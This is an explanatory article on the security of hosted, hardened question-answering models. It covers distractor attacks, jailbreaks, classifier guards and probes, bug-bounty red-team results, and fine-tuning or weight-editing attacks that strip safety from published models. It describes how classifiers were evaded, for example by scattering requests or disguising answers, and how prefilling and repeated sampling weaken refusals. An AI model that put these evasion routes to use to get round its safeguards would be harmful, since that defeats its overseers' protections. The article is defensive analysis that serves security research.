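# Hosting a hardened question-answering model as a cloud service: what changes for its security

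## What does it mean to host a hardened question-answering model?

A question-answering model is a computer program that takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. To host the model, a provider runs it on its own machines or a cloud company's and sends users only the answers. Developers harden the model by training it to withstand text written to make it answer wrongly or answer questions it should refuse. They usually also add separate checking programs around the model for the same purpose.

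### Two kinds of model and two kinds of hostile text

Some question-answering models receive a passage with each question and mark the answer in it. Rosenthal, Bornea and Sil (2021), in *Are Multilingual BERT models robust?*, built one on top of BERT, an earlier-generation language model. The model takes the question and passage together. Two small added layers then score each position in the passage, one as a possible start of the answer and the other as a possible end, and the answer is the text between the chosen start and end. Such a model can only return words from the passage, though it may pick the wrong ones.

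Other models write their own answers, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A project description from Virginia Tech distinguishes open-book systems, which look things up in an external collection, from closed-book ones, which answer from what the model learned in training. Many services now combine the two by having software fetch documents and a model write an answer from them.

An adversarial statement is text written to make a model give a wrong or disallowed answer. A distractor statement is an adversarial statement placed in the passage the model reads. The standard example comes from *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017). A paragraph about the Super Bowl reports that John Elway won game XXXIII at the age of 38, and the question asks which quarterback was 38 in that game. When Jia and Liang added a sentence about a quarterback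 called Jeff Dean, who wore jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the model changed its answer from Elway to Dean, although Elway was still correct.

Sentences like this one cut the average F1 score of sixteen published models from 75.4 to 36.4 out of 100. F1 measures the word overlap between a model's answer and the correct one. Human readers' scores fell only from 92.6 to 79.5, and Jia and Liang attribute much of that drop to ordinary mistakes. The models could not tell a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares words with it. They date from 2017, so the figures do not carry over to current systems.

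The other kind of adversarial statement is the jailbreak prompt. Suppose a model declines a plain request for instructions that would help someone make a dangerous substance. The user asks again, presenting the instructions as background for a scene in a novel. If the model now complies, the new wording is a jailbreak. If much the same wording works for a whole class of forbidden requests, it is a universal jailbreak. A distractor harms the person asking, whereas in a jailbreak that person is the attacker and the harm falls on somebody else. A model that only marks spans in a passage is of almost no use to a jailbreaker, because its answer was already in the passage.

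### The IBM patents

Two IBM patent documents describe training against distractors. *Training a question-answer dialog system to avoid adversarial attacks* (Rosenthal, Sil and colleagues, 2023), a US patent IBM applied for in September 2022, describes the method in its abstract. A computer turns a question into a statement with a gap for the answer, then fills the gap with a name picked at random from the training texts. The statement keeps the names from the question, so it looks like a direct answer. The computer inserts the statement into the passage and trains the system on the question with both the altered and the original passage.

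Three of the patent's four inventors had already tried the same kind of statement as an attack. In the 2021 paper by Rosenthal and colleagues, planting the statement lowered the F1 score of a model built on multilingual BERT from 89.0 to 13.0 on English questions, and that of a model built on English BERT from 86.0 to 39.3. People could spot the planted statement in 19 cases out of 20.

The second document, *Training a question-answer dialog sytem [sic] to avoid adversarial attacks*, has a broader abstract. The system trains on a collection of adversarial statements and then gains "adversarial policies" that identify several types of them. The abstract doesn't define these policies. IBM was not the first with the idea, since Rosenthal and her co-authors credit Jia and Liang with training a system on altered passages years earlier. Both abstracts concern false statements that lead to wrong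 answers, which are distractors in the sense used here. Neither mentions jailbreaks or cloud delivery. They describe how to train the system but don't specify where it runs or who may send it questions.

### From a model to a service

Training produces weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Inference means running the trained model to get an answer. A developer who publishes the weights lets anyone with suitable hardware run inference, retrain the model or leave out the checks around it. With hosted inference, the provider keeps the weights, and users reach the model through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format in which one program sends a request to another and gets a reply. This gives them query access, which means they can send inputs of their choice and see the replies.

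Opening a model to strangers makes attacks likely. *Defense game*, an explainer from Germany's Lamarr Institute, says that attacks are very unlikely in practice on a system that takes inputs only from an organisation's own reliable staff, and that the effort of hardening might be better spent on network security. That reasoning no longer applies once the same model is available through a public API.

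### One question's path through the service

Suppose a sports publisher runs a website on top of a hosted model, and a visitor types in the question about the 38-year-old quarterback. The publisher has an account with the provider and a key, a secret string that its software attaches to every request. The publisher sees an account page and a bill. The provider sees which account sent each request and from what network address, but not who is at the keyboard, so it cannot distinguish the publisher from anyone else who has the key.

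The request arrives at a gateway, a server that checks the key and counts requests against the account's rate limit, the most traffic it may send in a given time. If the account exceeds the limit, the sender gets an error instead of an answer. Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, lists this error as code 429. The provider also learns the timing and volume of each account's traffic at the gateway, whatever the requests contain.

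The request then goes to the input classifier, a type of classifier guard, which is a separate and usually smaller model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it scores as harmful. The quarterback question passes, and the visitor notices nothing. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* documents what happens when a request is blocked. The sender gets a technically successful reply with the stop reason "refusal", token counts and usually a policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio". The request still counts towards the rate limit. Anthropic also charges for refusals that come before any output in the three of the five named areas where it measures few false positives (harmless requests that a safeguard blocks). It does this to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards. The provider has the full text of the request and the classifier's score, while the user learns only the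 verdict and usually its category.

If the service works open-book, software searches a document collection and gives the model the best-matching passages. The visitor may see links to the sources or no sign of the search, but whoever runs the search knows exactly which documents it returned. Checking only the question would miss whatever is in those documents. Anthropic says in its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* that its classifiers review everything the model reads, including files and web search results. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a block.

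The model server is the machine that holds the weights and runs inference. At each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the server picks one. Engineers usually work with the logarithm of that probability, the log-probability, because the values for successive tokens then simply add up:

log P(answer) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ

An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 has log-probabilities of about −0.11 and −0.69. These sum to −0.80, so the whole answer has a probability of 0.45. Only some interfaces return these numbers, but the provider can record them all, along with every intermediate value inside the model. The model may also decline at this point because of its training, with no classifier involved. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* distinguishes this from a refusal by a classifier, although both are marked "refusal"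 for the user and only the category field shows which classifier acted.

An output classifier checks the answer, often while the model is still writing it. Since the Claude 4 models, Anthropic has used classifiers that can stop Claude's answer partway, so the user may see only the beginning of a reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Anthropic design called an exchange classifier. It examines the request first, then each batch of new tokens together with that request, because an answer can look harmless by itself but harmful next to the question.

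Their production version works in two stages. A linear probe, a simple formula applied to values the model already computes while writing, screens all traffic. Whatever it flags goes to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier model. The first stage can be oversensitive because a flag there leads only to a closer look. In a trial deployment on live traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges by Anthropic's own count, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been harmful, so the share of traffic flagged by mistake is at most 0.05%.

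The reply then travels back, and the visitor reads "John Elway". After a block, some services try again with another model. In Anthropic's own apps, a less capable Claude model answers by default and the user sees a notice about the switch; API customers have to turn this feature on. Last, the service writes a log entry, which the user never sees. A full entry would link the account, the time, the text in both directions and the classifiers' verdicts. A provider can compare today's request with last week's only if it has kept last week's. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 as compatible with "Zero Data Retention", the arrangement for customers who do not want their text kept. For Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a post on longform.social reports a mandatory retention period of 30 days, but this claim is second-hand.

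The company that trained the model may not run every part of this path. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also offers Claude Fable 5, and its documentation covers the same classifier refusals, so the guards apply there too. But the automatic retry on another model has no effect on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, a page in the manual for the testing software of Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's documentation lists one exception, a version on Google Cloud that Anthropic manages.

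### What an attacker can see

Security researchers classify attackers by how much of the model they can access. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as log-probabilities or other scores. An attacker with white-box access has the weights and can use them to calculate gradients, which measure exactly how a small change in the input would shift the output.

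Jia and Liang's experiments cover most of these levels of access. Four models scored 75.7 on average with clean passages. One planted sentence, chosen without any access to the model, lowered the average to about 43. With black-box access, the researchers could try up to five sentences per question and keep the one that drew the worst answer, which lowered the average to 31.3. A third method, which needed grey-box access, searched word by word using the probabilities that the model returned for its possible answers. It lowered the average to 6.7, but could take thousands of queries for a single question. Unlike the other two methods, it was also free to produce gibberish, so the returned probabilities account for only part of the extra damage.

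### Who the attackers are

Five kinds of attacker come up in the sections that follow, and they enter the service at different places.

- A paying user has an account, a key and query access, and wants an answer that the service should refuse. This person can run an adaptive attack, changing the wording in response to each refusal.
- An outsider who writes text that the service will read needs no account. It can be enough to edit a web page that the retrieval software later fetches. *Defending Against Disinformation Attacks in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2022) cites earlier findings that poisoned search collections cause large drops in accuracy in production systems.
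- A competitor copying the model sends many questions and trains a model of its own on the replies, a practice called distillation. Each request can look like ordinary custom. Anthropic directly blocks one variety, requests for the model's internal reasoning written out in full.
- A thief of credentials uses somebody else's key, and the log then points to the victim. If the stolen login belongs to an employee of the provider who can reach the weights, the thief may end up with white-box access.
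- Another tenant of the same cloud is a customer whose software shares physical machines or networks with the model server. This attacker may never send the model a question.

One person can fill several of these roles. A competitor that buys ten stolen keys can spread its copying over ten accounts, and the provider will see ten apparently unconnected customers in its log.

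## How is such a model hardened, and how far does hardening reach?

Developers harden a model by attacking it during training and correcting its responses to the attacks. They have to choose those attacks in advance, and the choice largely determines what the finished model can withstand.

### The training objective

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to make its average error on the training examples as small as possible. Adversarial training replaces each example with whichever altered version of it causes the largest error. In standard notation, the aim is:

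`min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ max_x′∈A(x) L(f_θ(x′), y) ]`

- θ (theta) stands for the weights, which training can change.
- x is an input, such as a question with its passage, and y is the correct answer.
- D is the range of questions the model will meet, and E is the average over them.
- A(x) is the set of altered inputs that an attacker may use in place of x, for instance the same passage with one false sentence added. x′ is one member of that set.
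- f_θ(x′) is the model's answer to the altered input.
- L is the loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse.

Suppose A(x) holds three altered passages, with losses of 0.1, 0.4 and 2.3. The formula's inner step picks the passage with a loss of 2.3, and the outer step changes the weights to reduce that loss. Another passage may then have the highest loss, so the inner step runs again.

If training reduces the whole expression to a small value, an attacker who chooses from A(x) cannot push the average loss on questions from D above that value. This guarantee covers only attacks in A(x), so a model trained against one added sentence has no guarantee against two, or against a reworded question. For jailbreaks, A(x) would have to contain every wording of a forbidden request, which nobody can list. Even a well-defined set usually contains far too many sentences to find the worst one, so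 developers train on a sample of attacks, which gives an estimate rather than a guarantee.

### Training against planted sentences

The 2021 experiments by Rosenthal and colleagues are old and use small models, but they show the whole process. Their program builds the kind of false statement that the IBM patent describes. It analyses the grammar of a question, finds the question word and marks the names, then applies one of eight rules. For example, "When did Destiny's Child release their second album?" becomes "Destiny's Child released their second album in ___".

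The program fills the gap with a random name of the same type as the answer the model gives when it is not under attack. It makes up dates and numbers. It then inserts the finished statement at a random position in the passage, because a model easily learns to recognise a distractor that always comes at the beginning or end.

The program can also leave the answer out, or swap one of the names in the question for another, which gives four types of statement. The table shows an example of each for the question "What is the oldest cafe in Paris?", with invented names. The scores are F1 scores on SQuAD, a standard set of English questions about Wikipedia passages.

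F1 combines precision, the share of words in the model's answer that also occur in the correct answer, and recall, the share of words in the correct answer that the model gave. F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If the correct answer is "John Elway" and the model returns "quarterback John Elway", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. A wrong name that shares no words with the correct answer scores 0. The published figure is the average over all questions, multiplied by 100.

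| Type of statement | Example | Multilingual BERT | English BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No statement added | | 89.0 | 86.0 |
| Random answer, original question | "Hotel Adlon is the oldest cafe in Paris" | 13.0 | 39.3 |
| Random answer, one name swapped | "Hotel Adlon is the oldest cafe in Madrid" | 38.3 | 47.8 |
| No answer, one name swapped | "Is the oldest cafe in Madrid" | 62.5 | 76.9 |
| No answer, original question | "Is the oldest cafe in Paris" | 67.8 | 87.2 |

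The attack statement that looks most like a direct answer lowers scores the most. Multilingual BERT scored higher than English BERT on clean passages but lower under all four attacks, so a good ordinary score was no sign of resistance here. English BERT improved slightly under one type of attack. Rosenthal and colleagues suspect that the sentence used in that attack, which contained no false answer, helped steer the model to the real one.

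They then trained new models on the original passages plus altered ones, using one type of statement per model. They tested these on questions and passages in seven languages, often pairing a question in one language with a passage in another. The scores therefore start lower and aren't comparable with those in the table.

A model trained only on English material lost 2 to 4 points on clean passages, falling from 52.1 to between 48.3 and 50.1. It also regained only part of the score lost to the attack. When the most damaging type of statement appeared in the language of the passage, training on that type raised the score from 24.8 to 32.9. The training statements were all in English, so many of the test statements lay outside the training set. A second model, also trained on machine translations into the six other languages, recovered from 22.7 to 55.1 and lost only 0.3 points on clean passages.

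### Rounds of attack and retraining

A program with eight rules can only produce the kinds of sentence its rules describe. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) at Facebook instead had people look for attacks on a classifier that labels chat messages as safe or offensive. It was an early classifier of the kind now used as guards.

Researchers asked crowdworkers to write messages that the workers found offensive but the classifier would mark as safe. Each worker could earn up to five points, with two tries at each, and saw the classifier's verdict after every try. After collecting 1,000 successful messages, the researchers retrained the classifier on them and released the new version to the workers. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the latest one.

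Over three rounds, the average worker's score fell from 4.56 points out of 5 to 2.56 and then 1.6. Swear words appeared in only 1.2% of the offensive messages from the third round, compared with 18.2% of those that other workers wrote with no classifier to beat. The third-round workers relied more on negation.

The researchers then let workers write replies within a conversation, where a harmless-looking sentence can be cruel in context. The score went back up to 2.89 against the classifier that had just been through three rounds. The retraining had also cost some accuracy on ordinary material: on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, the F1 score fell from 83.3 to 78.0. (For a classifier, precision is the share of flagged messages that really are offensive, and recall is the share of offensive messages that it flags.)

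*Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2021) moved the attack from the classifier to the chatbot. Crowdworkers held 5,784 conversations with various chatbots and tried to provoke unsafe replies. The researchers used the results to train a new safety classifier, and compared two ways of using classifiers. In one, a classifier checked each message and each reply, and the service changed the subject whenever the classifier flagged either. In the other, which they called "baked-in" safety, they used a classifier only to prepare the chatbot's training data, replacing unsafe examples with a change of subject.

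Human judges rated the unprotected chatbot's replies safe in 55% of 180 hostile conversations, compared with 78.3% for the chatbot with baked-in safety and 94.4% for the one behind the new classifier. Part of the gap between the two protected chatbots comes from the difference in classifiers, because the baked-in version had learned from an older one, which reached 83.9% when it checked messages directly. People found both protected chatbots about as engaging as the original. Xu and colleagues also noted that anyone who has a copy of the system can remove the separate classifier.

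At Anthropic, language models now write many of the attacks used in training. A model receives descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and writes new attempts, some of them long or spread over several messages. Experienced human attackers then test the finished system for prize money.

### Refusal training with classifier guards

Both approaches that Xu and colleagues compared are still used, usually together, as refusal training for the model and classifier guards around it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured what each part contributes in Anthropic's system, using a sample of prompts from people who had tried to break it. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of the prompts, and refusal training reduced this only to about 14%. An input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The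 16% figure is low because many attackers had reworded their questions until they were nearly harmless.

The classifiers learn from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is and isn't allowed. For example, it allows explaining high-school chemistry but not helping someone obtain restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes requests and answers for every category on the list. Software then creates more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers add the machine-written attacks and a large pool of harmless requests from contractors, and train smaller language models to tell harmful from harmless.

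The output classifier estimates after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful. Late in its training, only the highest score so far in the answer counts. This matches the deployed service, where a single score above the threshold permanently stops the answer.

The constitution makes the set A(x) in the training objective much larger and quicker to extend, because a developer can add a category by writing a sentence. But the set still contains only the listed subjects and the techniques somebody thought to include.

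Sharma and colleagues report that the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations. The increase was not statistically significant, according to Anthropic's announcement of the system. Refusals rose more noticeably on questions about chemistry. Running the classifiers increased the computation needed to produce an answer by 23.7%.

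### Two tests by human attackers

Anthropic first offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get a prototype to answer ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 active participants spent about 4,700 hours on it (plausibly 3,200 to 7,400). None of them got all ten answers with one jailbreak, even though an answer counted if it had half the detail an unguarded model would give. This result is weak evidence of how a usable service would hold up, because the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

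One report looked like a success until the team found a programming error in the software around the classifier. The classifier had correctly flagged the answer, but the service kept sending up to 128 more tokens.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. By Anthropic's count, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge, in more than 300,000 interactions. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did after that. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case.

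The conditions favoured the attackers in two ways. They learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas a provider can watch for repeated attempts and retrain the classifiers. But real attackers may have more than a week and a stronger motive than prize money.

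### A cheaper successor

Cunningham and colleagues tested the 2025 design further and then rebuilt it in steps. They counted a jailbreak as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
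| 2025 design: separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier that reads request and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, cheap classifier first | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, probe first | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The system needs much less computation because the probe reuses the model's own computations, adding almost none, and sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. There the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The paper's 40-fold reduction in computation is relative to its own exchange classifier, and the reduction relative to the 2025 design is about 29-fold. Anthropic estimates the remaining overhead at roughly 1% of the computation for Claude Opus 4.

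The probe has to score an answer while the model is still writing it, but the training labels apply only to whole exchanges. Ordinary training would penalize the probe for passing the harmless opening of an answer that later became harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens and gave the most weight to the places where the probe was most confident of harm.

In the researchers' own comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% with the older design to 0.05% with the final version, and both intermediate versions refused less than the final one. Anthropic reports a larger drop of 87% because it compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025.

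The gain in security over the intermediate versions is also uncertain. At the rate of the two-stage system without a probe, 198,000 attempts would turn up between one and two serious jailbreaks, and attackers found one in the final system. The researchers had also changed the prize rules, the questions and the guarded model between some of the tests. The evidence that the final system is better than the 2025 design is somewhat stronger, since that design's rate would give three or four serious jailbreaks over the same number of attempts. The paper does establish that the new system costs far less and showed no sign of being weaker.

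### Combining defences

Most providers don't have Anthropic's classifiers, but they can combine published defences. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested 15 jailbreak defences, alone and together. Some check the request, some rewrite it before the model sees it, and some check the answer. Luo and Han started with 19 attacks, each using a single message and black-box access to the model, and kept five effective ones for the main tests.

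No defence was best at everything. The strongest single guard on requests cut the success of the attacks by 79.9%, and the strongest on answers cut it by 70.8%. Rewriting the request cut it by 18.1% with the best single method and by 30.5% with the best combination. Using two guards on the request and two on the answer cut it by 94.6%, but added about half a second per answer and lowered a score for the quality of ordinary answers by 7.8%. A larger combination with all three kinds of defence cut it by 97.4% but added more than two seconds.

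The layers don't fail independently. The pair of guards on requests let through 17.7% of the attacks that used to succeed, and the pair on answers let through 16.3%. If their misses were unrelated, only about 3% would get past both pairs. In the test 5.4% did, which suggests that some attacks are good at evading both. This comparison is rough because the figures are averages. Combining defences that work differently therefore helps. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe agreed with a separate classifier less often than two separate classifiers agreed with each other, and that the mixed pair stopped more attacks.

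Luo and Han repeated their test on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with mostly new harmful requests. The four-guard combination cut attack success by 92.3% and 96.1%. It also blocked 7 to 8% of a set of borderline but harmless requests, which are a much harder test than ordinary traffic. The results show that the defences also work on new models and subjects, but not how well they would work against a new attack method, because the test used the same five methods as before. Luo and Han chose those methods for their success on undefended models and acknowledge that they may have missed attacks aimed at a particular defence.

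### Attacks outside the training set

Three of the older studies allow a direct comparison because each trained a model on one kind of attack, tested it on another, and also trained a model on the second kind. The figures are F1 scores, for answers in the first row and for detecting offensive messages in the other two.

| Study and training attacks | Score on the familiar attack | New attack | Score on the new attack | Score after training on it |
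|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenthal and colleagues: statements without an answer | 57.8 | Statements with a false answer | 38.0 | 55.1 |
| Dinan and colleagues: first-round messages | 71.8 | Third-round messages | 32.1 | 59.9 |
| Xu and colleagues: earlier collections of offensive messages | 85.9 | Conversations with chatbots | 60.7 | 80.8 |

In all three cases the model did much worse on the new attack, and training on that attack recovered most of the loss. The earlier training still helped, since the model in the first row scored 22.7 on statements with a false answer when it had no such training. The direction of transfer also matters. When Rosenthal and colleagues trained on the most damaging type of statement, the model scored at least 55.9 on each of the three milder types. The second row probably exaggerates the problem, because workers had picked the third-round messages for getting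 past a closely related classifier.

Sharma and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they tested their guarded model on thousands of jailbreak attempts that used techniques missing from their training data. It refused more than 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model alone. But most were fixed attempts assembled from a list of known techniques, some of which had come from attacks on the team's own prototypes. An attacker with query access can instead keep revising a prompt until something works.

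Cunningham and colleagues later found two classes of attack that got past the 2025 design. One scatters a request through a longer text so that no single part looks harmful, and the other gets the model to disguise its answer. Both exploited a weakness that the earlier test had not revealed, which was that one classifier read only requests and the other read only answers.

Resistance to known attacks therefore predicts fairly well how a model will handle variations on them, but predicts poorly what a determined person will find. Hardening does mean that finding a working attack takes more work. Against the 2025 design, attackers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of the four jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions. Against the exchange classifier, they found one such jailbreak, which took 100 hours.

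Attackers can also end up with worse answers. Two attacks of the newer kind lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. Because the two results differ so much, Cunningham and colleagues think other attacks could do less damage. No one found a universal jailbreak in their 1,736-hour test of the final system. Experts working outside the prize programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without the probe, using automated tools and considerable effort.

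## What changes when users get an interface instead of the weights?

A developer with a hardened model can keep it for its own staff, host it for outside customers, or publish the weights for anyone to download. The hardening may be identical in all three cases, but outsiders can do very different things to the model in each.

| | Model kept private | Model hosted | Weights published |
|---|---|---|---|
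| Who can query it? | The developer's staff | Anyone with an account | Anyone with suitable hardware |
| Who can compute gradients? | The developer | The provider | Anyone with a copy |
| Who can retrain it? | The developer | The provider, and customers to a limited degree if the provider sells fine-tuning | Anyone with a copy |
| Who can remove its classifier guards? | The developer | The provider | Anyone who runs a copy |
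| Who sees the traffic? | The developer | The provider | Whoever runs each copy |
| Who can withdraw or repair it? | The developer | The provider | Nobody can recall the copies; the developer can only publish a better version |

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to suit it to one task. The hosted column applies only if the provider keeps the weights private. If a company hosts a model that anyone can download, an attacker can develop an attack on their own copy and send the company's service only the finished version.

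### Why published weights make hardening removable

Safety training changes the weights, so anyone who holds the weights can change them again. In the training objective described earlier, the attacker chooses only the altered input x′, while the weights θ stay fixed during the attack. Someone attacking a hosted model is in the same position. Someone with a copy can choose new weights θ′ as well:

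`hosted: choose x′ to make H(f_θ(x′)) as large as possible`

`published: choose x′ and θ′ to make H(f_θ′(x′)) as large as possible, while U(θ′) ≥ 0.9 × U(θ)`

H is a score for how harmful an answer is, and U is the model's score on a test of general ability. The condition on U matters because careless retraining can make a model much less capable. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) retrained Qwen3-8B for maximum harm without this condition. Its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning fell from 59% to 18%, so its harmful answers were probably of little use.

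In their main tests they therefore allowed a loss of at most a tenth. They attacked 21 published models of up to 8 billion weights in nine ways, most of which involved retraining on harmful material. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result. On a scale from 0 to 1, every model scored above 0.74 for harmfulness. Some refused little even before tampering (one scored 0.64), but five were versions other researchers had specially defended. The best of those five, which used a defence called TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12. It also scored only about 18% on the ability test before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model.

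Hossain and colleagues then ran their own tests of seven defences on three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some helped against a deliberately weak attack that used little training and only 2% harmful data. One defence, which the researchers had tuned against that attack, lowered the harm score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. In preliminary tests, two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, had harm scores of 0.86 and 0.93 after harmful retraining, so their size did not protect them.

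The same paper cites a 2025 review that found a similar gap between claims and results. Developers often report that these defences survive thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile retraining, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. The most that outside testers had confirmed was several hundred steps.

An attacker may not need to retrain the model at all. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) examines TAR and another defence, SEAM. TAR simulates hostile retraining during safety training to find weights that keep the model refusing afterwards. SEAM ties harmful and useful abilities together, so that retraining for harm also damages the model. Neither defence reliably removes what the model already knows.

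Kuo and colleagues suppressed the refusals by editing the weights directly. An 8-billion-weight Llama model protected by SEAM gave harmful answers to at most 2% of the requests in each of three test sets before the edit, and to between 73% and 96% after it. TAR resisted the edit better, with rates of 26% to 62%, although its rate on one test set was already 29% before the edit. These are worst-case figures, because the researchers counted a request as answered if any of 96 settings worked. But ten well-chosen settings achieved about 85% of the full effect.

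All this evidence concerns refusals. Hossain and colleagues did not focus on models whose developers had kept dangerous material out of the training data, where removing refusals would expose less. Resistance to distractors faces a different threat. The owner of a copy gains nothing by making it easier to mislead, but an outsider could download a copy and use it to design distractors for other people's copies.

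Owners can also lose the hardening by accident. *HyperSafe* (2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless data raised the rate of harmful answers from under 5% to over 40%. Public model collections offer many retrained versions of well-known models, including some whose makers removed the refusals on purpose. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes this as a supply-chain risk, because organisations may reuse these versions without repeating the safety training.

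### What hosting adds to a private model

The only users of a private model are staff, whom the employer knows and can question about a strange request. Hosting opens the model to strangers. The provider usually knows little about them beyond their account, and someone it bans may come back under another name.

Strangers can also automate their attempts. Suppose that one attempt in 10,000 succeeds by luck, so p = 0.0001. The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is:

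`1 − (1 − p)^n`

If each attempt independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past the model's defenses, the chance of at least one success is about 1% after 100 attempts, 63% after 10,000 and 99% after 50,000. A curious employee might type 100 questions, while a program can send 50,000 if the rate limit allows it. Real attempts aren't independent. A prompt that fails once will often fail again, but an attacker who learns from each reply can do much better than chance. Participants in Anthropic's week-long public challenge averaged roughly 900 interactions each.

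In return, the provider gets a record of what real attackers try. It can use this in the next round of hardening, whereas the developer of a private model has to imagine the attacks or pay people to invent them.

### What each feature gives away

How much an outsider learns from each query depends on the interface. The answer text alone shows an attacker whether a jailbreak worked and gives a competitor training data for a copy of the model. A provider has to send answers to run the service, but it can choose when to send them. Many services stream the text as the model writes it so that users don't have to wait. If a classifier then stops an answer partway, the user still has the beginning. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) warn in *STACK* that these partial answers may themselves disclose harmful material.

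Access is grey-box when the interface also returns signals such as confidence scores and log-probabilities. These show how close the model came to answering differently, even when the text stays the same. They help an attacker see which failed prompts almost worked, which speeds up the search for one that does, and they can help someone reconstruct parts of the model.

Honest customers need the scores too. The sports publisher from the earlier example could send every answer with a probability below 0.6 to an editor. According to McKenzie and colleagues, some commercial services return probabilities for each token. A provider that withholds them could still flag doubtful answers, which would preserve much of the benefit while giving attackers a coarser signal.

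Repeated sampling means asking the same question several times. Most models pick each token partly at random, so a model that refuses a prompt nine times may answer it on the tenth. Many interfaces also offer a setting called temperature, T. The server raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. If the model would start a refusal with probability 0.9 and a harmful answer with probability 0.1, a temperature of 2 changes these to 0.75 and 0.25.

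Customers use low temperatures for consistency and high ones for variety, and they repeat questions to see whether the answers agree. Anthropic's *Claude Platform*, the release notes for its API, states that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 reject any temperature other than the default. LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support*, documentation for software that connects applications to AI models, lists the setting as unsupported on Opus 5 too. Because customers can still repeat a question, an attacker can keep asking until the model gives the answer they want, but can't adjust the temperature to make that answer more likely.

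Some interfaces let the customer write the first words of the answer, which the model then continues. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide online in 2025, recommended this for producing fixed data formats, skipping introductions and keeping a fictional character consistent. Prefilling can weaken refusals, because a model usually refuses in its first few words. In tests by Kuo and colleagues on Llama models without extra defences, prefilling raised the rate of harmful answers from 13% to 20% on the largest model and from 16% to 37% on a smaller one.

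Anthropic dropped the feature with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and LiteLLM lists it as unsupported on Opus 5. Customers who need a fixed data format can use structured outputs, which Anthropic had made generally available a week earlier. Those who used the feature to keep a character consistent have to rely on instructions instead.

System instructions are text that a customer's software sends along with the conversation. Developers train models to give them priority over the user's messages, and the publisher needs them to keep the model to sports. But an attacker with an account writes both the system instructions and the questions, and can use that priority to argue for a forbidden answer. In *SoK*, a survey of 272 studies collected up to May 2026, Hong, Wu and colleagues released 445,752 jailbreaks that pair system instructions with user messages.

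In May 2026 Anthropic began letting customers of Claude Opus 4.8 insert new system instructions during a conversation. This helps with long tasks whose rules change, but a badly written application could now insert a visitor's words as system instructions, giving them the customer's authority. Classifier guards limit the damage if they process the whole exchange, since they can assess a request regardless of who wrote it.

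### Customer fine-tuning

Customer fine-tuning is the feature that comes closest to handing over the weights. In the process that *Safety at One Shot* (2026) describes, the customer uploads examples, the provider trains the model on them, and the customer uses the result through the API. The customer influences the weights without seeing them. The provider remains responsible for the answers and may face legal liability for harmful ones.

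Companies use fine-tuning to teach a model their vocabulary and style. In a 2025 report quoted by the software company Tessl, OpenAI compared a fine-tuned model to a tailored suit.

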